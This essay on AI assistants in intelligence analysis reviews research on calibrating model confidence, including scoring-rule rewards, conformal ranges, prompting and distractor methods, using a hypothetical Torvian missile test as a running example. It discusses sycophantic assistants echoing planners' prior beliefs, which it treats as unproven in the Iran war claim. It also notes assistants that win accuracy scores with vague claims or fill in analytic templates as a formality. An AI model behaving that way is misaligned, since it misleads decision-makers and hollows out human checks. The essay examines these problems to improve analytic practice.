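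The essay contains no experiment on analysts, so it can't show how common these problems are. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive text does support its first warning. The warning about lost mentoring is plausible, but a junior analyst could also learn a lot by finding the faults in an assistant's draft.

In *Judgment Under tempo* (September 2026), Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and easy reading gradually make restraint harder to sustain. In Edmondson's account, this pressure comes from the system rather than from anyone's intention, and it rarely causes an immediate error.

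An agency's workflow can influence drafts much as raters influence a model. If managers more readily approve clear, quick drafts, analysts and assistants will produce more of them, even if the underlying model is perfectly calibrated. An agency that found its AI-assisted assessments overconfident would therefore have to examine which drafts its managers approve, as well as the effects of preference tuning.

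In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they can't observe the world and make sense of it themselves. An AI assistant adds a step to this chain of delegation. Decision-makers rely on an analyst who may in turn rely on a model, and they can't check either.

In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more that the agencies will move too slowly. Schlickenmaier thinks customers' demands and advances in generative AI call for radical change, and warns that without it the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

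Edmondson and Schlickenmaier can both be right. A careful assessment is of no use to a minister who has already decided, but an overconfident one that arrives in time may do harm. How much delay a better-calibrated assessment is worth depends on the decision. A minister deciding whether to call up reserves tonight needs the best estimate available tonight, with its weaknesses stated.

### Checks that people skip

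The best argument for assistants is that human analysts often don't follow the standards fully. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief recalled that very few assessments used the probability scale, and the analysts Dhami, Belton and Mandel studied skipped steps of the technique they had been told to use. Participants in the CETaS study said time pressure limited them to the sources that seemed most relevant. They wanted AI to sort through more material, corroborate sources and argue against a draft's conclusion.

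Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI tools demonstrably find things that other methods miss, refusing to use them breaches the British standard of comprehensive coverage. One participant feared an "intelligence failure" if analysts could not keep up with the growing volume of data. The researchers also warn that checking an assistant's output by hand could use up much of the time the assistant saves.

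Even a mediocre check can be worthwhile if it happens every time. Suppose analysts have time to look for missing alternatives in only 30% of drafts, and find 90% of the serious omissions in those drafts, or 27% overall. An assistant that checks every draft and finds only 60% of serious omissions would find more than twice as many. If analysts also kept up their own checks, and their misses were independent of the assistant's, together they would find about 71%.

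These figures are invented. The benefit depends on whether the analysts keep checking drafts themselves. If they stopped altogether and the assistant found fewer than 27% of the omissions, the agency would be worse off than before, even though every draft would carry a record of a completed check.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* objects to treating AI merely as a way to do existing work faster, which is a fair criticism of how some supporters measure success. At the SCSP event in April, the retired CIA executive Wayne McCool argued that the true measure was scalability and completeness, and his former colleague Bruce Frost emphasized faster credible assessments. An agency could meet all of these goals without learning whether events it calls "likely" happen 65% or 95% of the time. The CETaS study suggests using AI to estimate the accuracy of past key judgments, which would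 address this more directly.

The checks could also become a formality. The Cipher Brief, in an article on reforming analytic tradecraft, warns that the standards could turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". An assistant can fill in a template of assumptions and alternatives in seconds, whether or not anyone has thought about them. The AI coworkers Ellis described would both draft judgments and compare drafts with the standards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results suggest that a model that does both in one conversation will be too confident in its own text.

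McCool also recommended letting analysts experiment widely while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. This protects policymakers from the crudest errors, but it is less effective against a polished draft that is wrong only in its degree of certainty, because an analyst may see no need to refine it.

### The claim about the Iran war

A claim circulated in 2026 that sycophantic AI misled the planners of the war with Iran. Laboratory tests of sycophancy make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show whether it operated in this case. The claim is true only if the planners used an assistant for the relevant judgments, its answers leaned towards what they already believed, and those answers affected their plans.

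The strongest evidence would be the planners' prompts, the model's answers, and the drafts from before and after those answers. Investigators could then give the same model the same material without the planners' opinions, or with the opposite ones, and see whether its answers changed. A list of the AI tools the armed forces had bought would prove only that they could have used them.

Ratcliffe's speech doesn't supply this evidence. He credited the CIA with the intelligence behind the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, and with a "technology-enabled search" that helped rescue an American airman during the 2026 war. He did not describe an assistant advising anyone on whether to fight or how Iran would respond. Success at finding an airman is also little evidence of skill at predicting a government's reaction, which is a very different task.

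According to the Just Security article on the war, the agencies gave their warnings and the president preferred more optimistic advice, an explanation that doesn't require AI. An assistant might have reinforced that preference, but the claim that it misled the planners is conjecture without the prompts and drafts.

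## Trials of remedies in training and in working practice

An analyst has fewer errors to catch if the assistant states its uncertainty well. Leng and colleagues reduced overconfidence by correcting the reward, but under one of their formulas a model that is 65% sure never earns a higher reward by saying so. Developers can do better when they know the right answers. An agency that buys a finished assistant has to rely on statistical corrections, instructions and the order in which its analysts work.

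### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. They then rewarded it with

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is 2pq − q². As with any proper scoring rule, the best q is p, and the average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

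Suppose a model estimates a 65% chance of a Torvian missile test. Its average score is 0.42 if it predicts a test with 65% confidence, and 0.33 if it claims 95% confidence. If it predicts no test with 35% confidence, which also matches its estimate, its average score is only 0.12.

The correctness term is necessary because a model rewarded on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic penalty can't replace the Brier score, because it has no upper limit. Under the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while the absurd answer would earn zero.

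They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to work from incomplete evidence, as analysts do. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and maths:

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
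|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| Rewarded with the formula above | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100, which happens when a model claims near certainty every time. The new reward almost removed the error on familiar kinds of question and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets it halved the error to 21 points, which is still large enough for a model to claim 90% confidence when its chance of being right is 69%.

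Telling the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure cut its error on similar questions from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula in a different form, with a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, it cut the calibration error from 38 to 5 points while accuracy rose by about one point.

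They also compared the scoring-rule reward with methods that need less compute. Adjusting the temperature halved the calibration error, but the model still gave more than 50% confidence in over half of its wrong answers. Fine-tuning on examples labelled with confidence levels reduced that share to 7–9%, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly. The scoring-rule reward reduced the share to 3% and slightly improved accuracy.

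### Flagging doubt before the answer

A percentage at the end of an answer doesn't show which step was weak. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another version to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. The model earned 5 points for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Under these rewards, a model should use the marker whenever its chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. It would leave a 65% forecast about Torvia unmarked, and a developer who wanted a marker there would have to raise the penalty for unmarked errors.

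After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better formatting, because the original model ended only 59% of its responses with an answer in the required form, while the trained model nearly always did.

The flags are most useful when they prompt further action. In a further test, the models could look up evidence when they were unsure. The version that stated its confidence looked up evidence for 48% of questions and got 42% exactly right. The original model got 28% right when it looked up evidence for every question. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better-timed searches from that of the training itself. Still, an agency could use the same signal to send an analyst back to the source documents.

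### When a model never tries low numbers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses a model produces, so it rarely had a chance to reward a low figure. They added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning to widen the range of confidence levels the model stated.

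The researchers collected 50 answers from the model for each maths question. They set the confidence target for a right answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%, and the target for a wrong answer halfway between the success rate and 0%. With a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. Across all 50 answers these targets average 60%, so they match the model's success rate on the question while still separating right answers from wrong ones.

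Most of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%, so Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned its reasoning only from correct answers, but learned confidence from both correct and incorrect ones.

These are the calibration errors for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions:

| Training | Maths | Other questions |
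|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34 points | 47 points |
| Correctness reward only | 32 points | 52 points |
| Constructed confidence targets only | 14 points | 25 points |
| Damani and colleagues' reward only | 14 points | 31 points |
| Constructed targets, then that reward | 9 points | 18 points |

The extra stage also helped four other training methods, without lowering their average accuracy. But on the non-maths questions, all five combinations had errors of 17–19 points. The constructed targets on their own made the model slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones outside maths, though its calibration improved.

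### Rewarding the reader's forecast

A developer can train an assistant to give honest percentages and still get overconfident prose around them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by scoring the forecast a reader makes after reading the text. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, another small open model, in two steps.

The researchers first had Llama write many paragraphs on the same topic, and had another model summarise them, stating a confidence for each claim. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same singer, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that name. They then trained Llama to write in the style of these summaries. In the second step, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader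 assigned to the right answer.

If the true chance of a Torvian test is 65%, a text that leads readers to estimate 65% receives an average reward of −0.65, and one that leads them to estimate 95% receives −1.08. The reward depends on everything that shapes the reader's estimate, including a run of confident sentences before a cautious conclusion. It could also discourage the model from using a word like "unlikely" to mean 40% if people kept taking it to mean 15% and the simulated reader made the same mistake.

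People who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only for accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions and to biographies, which the model had not been trained on.

The trial was easier than intelligence work in two ways. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which a minister won't do. They also note that the trained model made more imprecise claims in its biographies, and these still counted as correct. One biography described it as "certain" that a racing car designer had had a profound impact on his sport, but expressed doubt about where he was born. An assistant could get a good accuracy score by making vague statements, much as the Canadian analysts' forecasts that used "might"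 went untested in the forecast audit.

Later work gives each claim its own confidence score, which would suit an assessment that contains many judgments. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to produce these scores in long factual texts and reports that they stay well calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an agency couldn't apply it to most commercial assistants. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model split its reasoning into separate claims, give each a probability, and leave out the doubtful ones if required. In an intelligence draft, leaving out doubtful claims could remove an unlikely alternative that the customer needed to know about.

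Human feedback can also be part of the remedy. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists CONQORD, which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve stated confidence.

### Questions unlike the training data

The weaker results on unfamiliar questions leave it unclear what the models have learned. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict whether they would correctly answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of the training set to see how well the skill would transfer.

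Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training the correlation was 0.73, but for this second figure the researchers read the confidence from inside the model instead of asking for it in words. The trained confidence followed the model's accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others.

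Consistency is a useful sign that an answer is correct, since a capable model often gives the same answer repeatedly because it is right. It fails as a sign when the model reliably chooses the same wrong answer. In one model's results, confidence was far too high on many medical questions that the model almost always got wrong. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that it may be unable to distinguish the two internally.

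An assistant trained on hundreds of past election forecasts might give excellent probabilities for the next election. But if Torvia has never tested this type of missile, the assistant's "80%" could mean only that it would give the same answer most times an analyst asked. Israeli analysts had the same difficulty in 1973, when they consistently judged that Egypt would not go to war without new bombers and were wrong.

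This experiment's results may not carry over to forecasts by leading assistants, because its models were small enough to run on one chip, they answered from memory without reasoning, and the questions had fixed answers. But the results agree with those of Damani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, whose models also lost much of their calibration outside the subject they were trained on. An agency should therefore test an assistant on new countries and new kinds of event before trusting its percentages for them.

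### Developers' written rules

The leading developers now train their models using documents that set out how the models should express uncertainty. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". This covers excessive hedging as well as overconfidence.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank outcomes from best to worst as a "confident right answer", a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a "confident wrong answer". The ranking is sensible, but how much hedging it produces depends on how much better each outcome is rated than the next.

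Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model that is 65% sure averages 0.6 points if it answers confidently and 0.3 if it hedges, so it should write "will". If a confident error loses 4 points instead, the confident answer averages −0.1 and hedging is better. Both sets of points fit OpenAI's order. Even with a written rule, only tests of the model's answers can show how it behaves.

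### Widening a model's ranges

Analysts often estimate quantities, such as the size of a stockpile. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs. For each, the models gave a best estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. More capable models did better, but giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help.

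Hobor and colleagues then widened the ranges using conformal prediction. For 30% of the questions, they divided the error of each estimate by the width of the model's range. They found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and used it to set the ranges for the remaining questions. Most groups of corrected ranges came close to the 95% target.

Suppose an assistant estimates that Torvia has 40 fuel trucks and gives a range of 35 to 45, which is 10 wide. If 95% of its past errors were no more than 1.8 times the stated width, the corrected range is 40 plus or minus 18, or 22 to 58.

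The figure of 1.8 has to be calculated from past cases with known answers, because the assistant's ranges alone don't show how wrong they tend to be. For a 95% range, the method needs at least 19 such cases to give its usual guarantee. Hobor and colleagues had at most 30 for each combination of model, setting and subject, which is so few that the width depends on the single largest past error. The guarantee also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. It holds only on average, so it can be met even when ranges are too narrow on hard questions, if they are too wide on easy ones.

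Few agencies track the accuracy of their forecasts, so most would have to start by recording outcomes. Mandel and Barnes's adjustment to the Canadian forecasts also depended on past outcomes. Agencies could first fit a correction to public questions, but it might fail on secret reports or once an adversary changed its methods.

Widening a range also does not improve the underlying estimate. "Between 22 and 58 trucks" may be honest, but a general could need better intelligence collection more than a clearer statement of what analysts don't know.

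Web search was also an unreliable remedy, making the estimates worse overall in a small preliminary trial. Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled, and GPT-5.2's apparent improvement was too uncertain to rely on.

### Telling the assistant to be careful

Instructions are the cheapest remedy, and the best test on forecasts is discouraging. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 forecasting questions with 38 different prompts. One prompt simply asked for a probability, and the researchers compared the others with it. These were some of the effects on the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement:

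| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed and explain why | −0.008 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful prompts had statistically clear effects. Both pushed forecasts further from 50%, apparently without adding enough knowledge to justify the shift. A second study with longer prompts and two early reasoning models found no prompt that reliably helped.

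The models' forecasts were on average only about 13 points from 50%, so the warning had little overconfidence to correct. Current assistants forecast much better and may respond differently to such a warning. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that adding a line about caution to its standard prompt will improve anything.

Prompts have more effect on wording. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 models hedged more on claims they contradicted when asked again. On a scale where 1 means that hedging matches consistency perfectly and random hedging scores about 0.5, the models scored 0.36–0.54 without special instructions. The best of several plain requests to express uncertainty raised this to 0.50–0.62. More elaborate prompts, which asked the model to reflect on its own confidence, improved the score by up to 61%, and people preferred the results to those of a simple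 request 83% of the time.

The measure compares the wording with the model's consistency, so a model that repeats the same error every time gets a perfect score for stating it confidently. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in trained confidence. Liu and colleagues found that two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy made the wording match the model's own uncertainty much less closely. An agency that tests whether the wording matches only accuracy, or only the model's uncertainty, could make the other match worse.

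Their results include versions of the open model Tülu 3 from before and after preference tuning. Without special instructions, both scored 0.40. With the best plain request, the scores were 0.52 and 0.53. For this model at least, preference tuning didn't noticeably weaken the ability to hedge when asked.

Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the confidence a model reports. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used different but equivalent wordings to ask two models how confident they were in a fixed set of answers. The figures moved by 4–8 points on average, and 4–9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models are steadier, and in *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave strongly correlated figures under two wordings. An agency that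 compares forecasts over time should still keep its wording fixed and test any change to it.

### Rating the alternatives separately

ICD 203 calls for alternatives, and considering them can also correct the main estimate. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) observed that a model often rates a claim as plausible just because the claim was presented to it. A model that knows nothing about an actor may give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990.

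The method has the model produce rival answers and rate each one in a separate query. If the ratings add up to more than 100%, it divides each by the total. Suppose an assistant gives 90% to a Torvian test within six months, 30% to a delayed test and 20% to a bluff. These add up to 140%, so the corrected figures are 64%, 21% and 14%. The full method also discounts rivals that overlap and averages the result with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

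This method reduced the calibration error by 8 and 9 points on two sets of trivia questions and by 5 or 6 points on biographies, compared with the best rival method. Ten queries with this method did better than asking the question 100 times. The separate ratings seem to matter, since Schoenegger and colleagues found no clear gain from asking for pros and cons in one reply.

The method depends on a good list of explanations. If the true explanation is missing, the total is too low and the others look too likely. An assistant can help write the list, although when Zhong and colleagues gave their models structured techniques, some models improved and others got worse.

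### Second opinions from other models

Asking the same model a question several times is a poor way to check its answer. Meyer and colleagues took three extra answers from each of two models to each of 100 trivia questions. One model got nine questions wrong at first, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. The other got eight wrong, and the same happened on two. The confidence the models stated with their first answers was a much better guide to which were wrong.

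Combining forecasts from several models may help because different models may make different mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues mention earlier work that did this among the promising approaches to forecasting, and the leading forecasting systems do it too. Their results don't isolate the benefit, because these systems also search for news and adjust their forecasts. An agency should examine disagreements between models before averaging their forecasts. If one model has found a report that the others missed, the average hides the most useful information.

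### Proposals without a direct trial

The obvious instruction for an intelligence assistant is to use the ICD 203 scale, but no published trial appears to have tested whether this improves a draft. The nearest evidence comes from training. Wang and colleagues' final model had a calibration error of 16 points on maths when it could choose only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, and 9 points when it used whole percentages. On other subjects, the errors were closer, at 20 and 18 points respectively. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose hedges according to the percentages people attach to them, and an agency could try the same with its own scale.

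A simpler option is to have the assistant give a percentage and let ordinary software insert the matching term. A 65% estimate would always become "likely (65%)", though the estimate itself could still be wrong.

Software could also require likelihood and analytic confidence in separate fields, which would satisfy the rule on separate sentences. Whether an assistant can judge the two separately still needs to be tested. A trial could replace the engineer's second-hand story about Torvia with a direct source of equal weight on the other side, or change the reliability of several reports while keeping the overall probability at 65%. A good assistant would keep the likelihood the same and change the confidence level and the reasons given for it. The trial would identify an assistant that always wrote "moderate", which a format check would miss.

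Better evidence supports asking for the assistant's estimate before showing it the analyst's view. Experiments by Huang and Zhang and by Yao and colleagues included runs without a user's opinion, and adding one changed many answers. These experiments show that the order affects the model, but they do not show whether asking first leads analysts to write better assessments.

An analyst could protect her own judgment by writing down a probability and her reasons before opening the assistant's draft. If her estimate is 40% and the assistant's is 65%, she can investigate the disagreement. If she reads the draft first, she may never find out that her own estimate would have been 40%.
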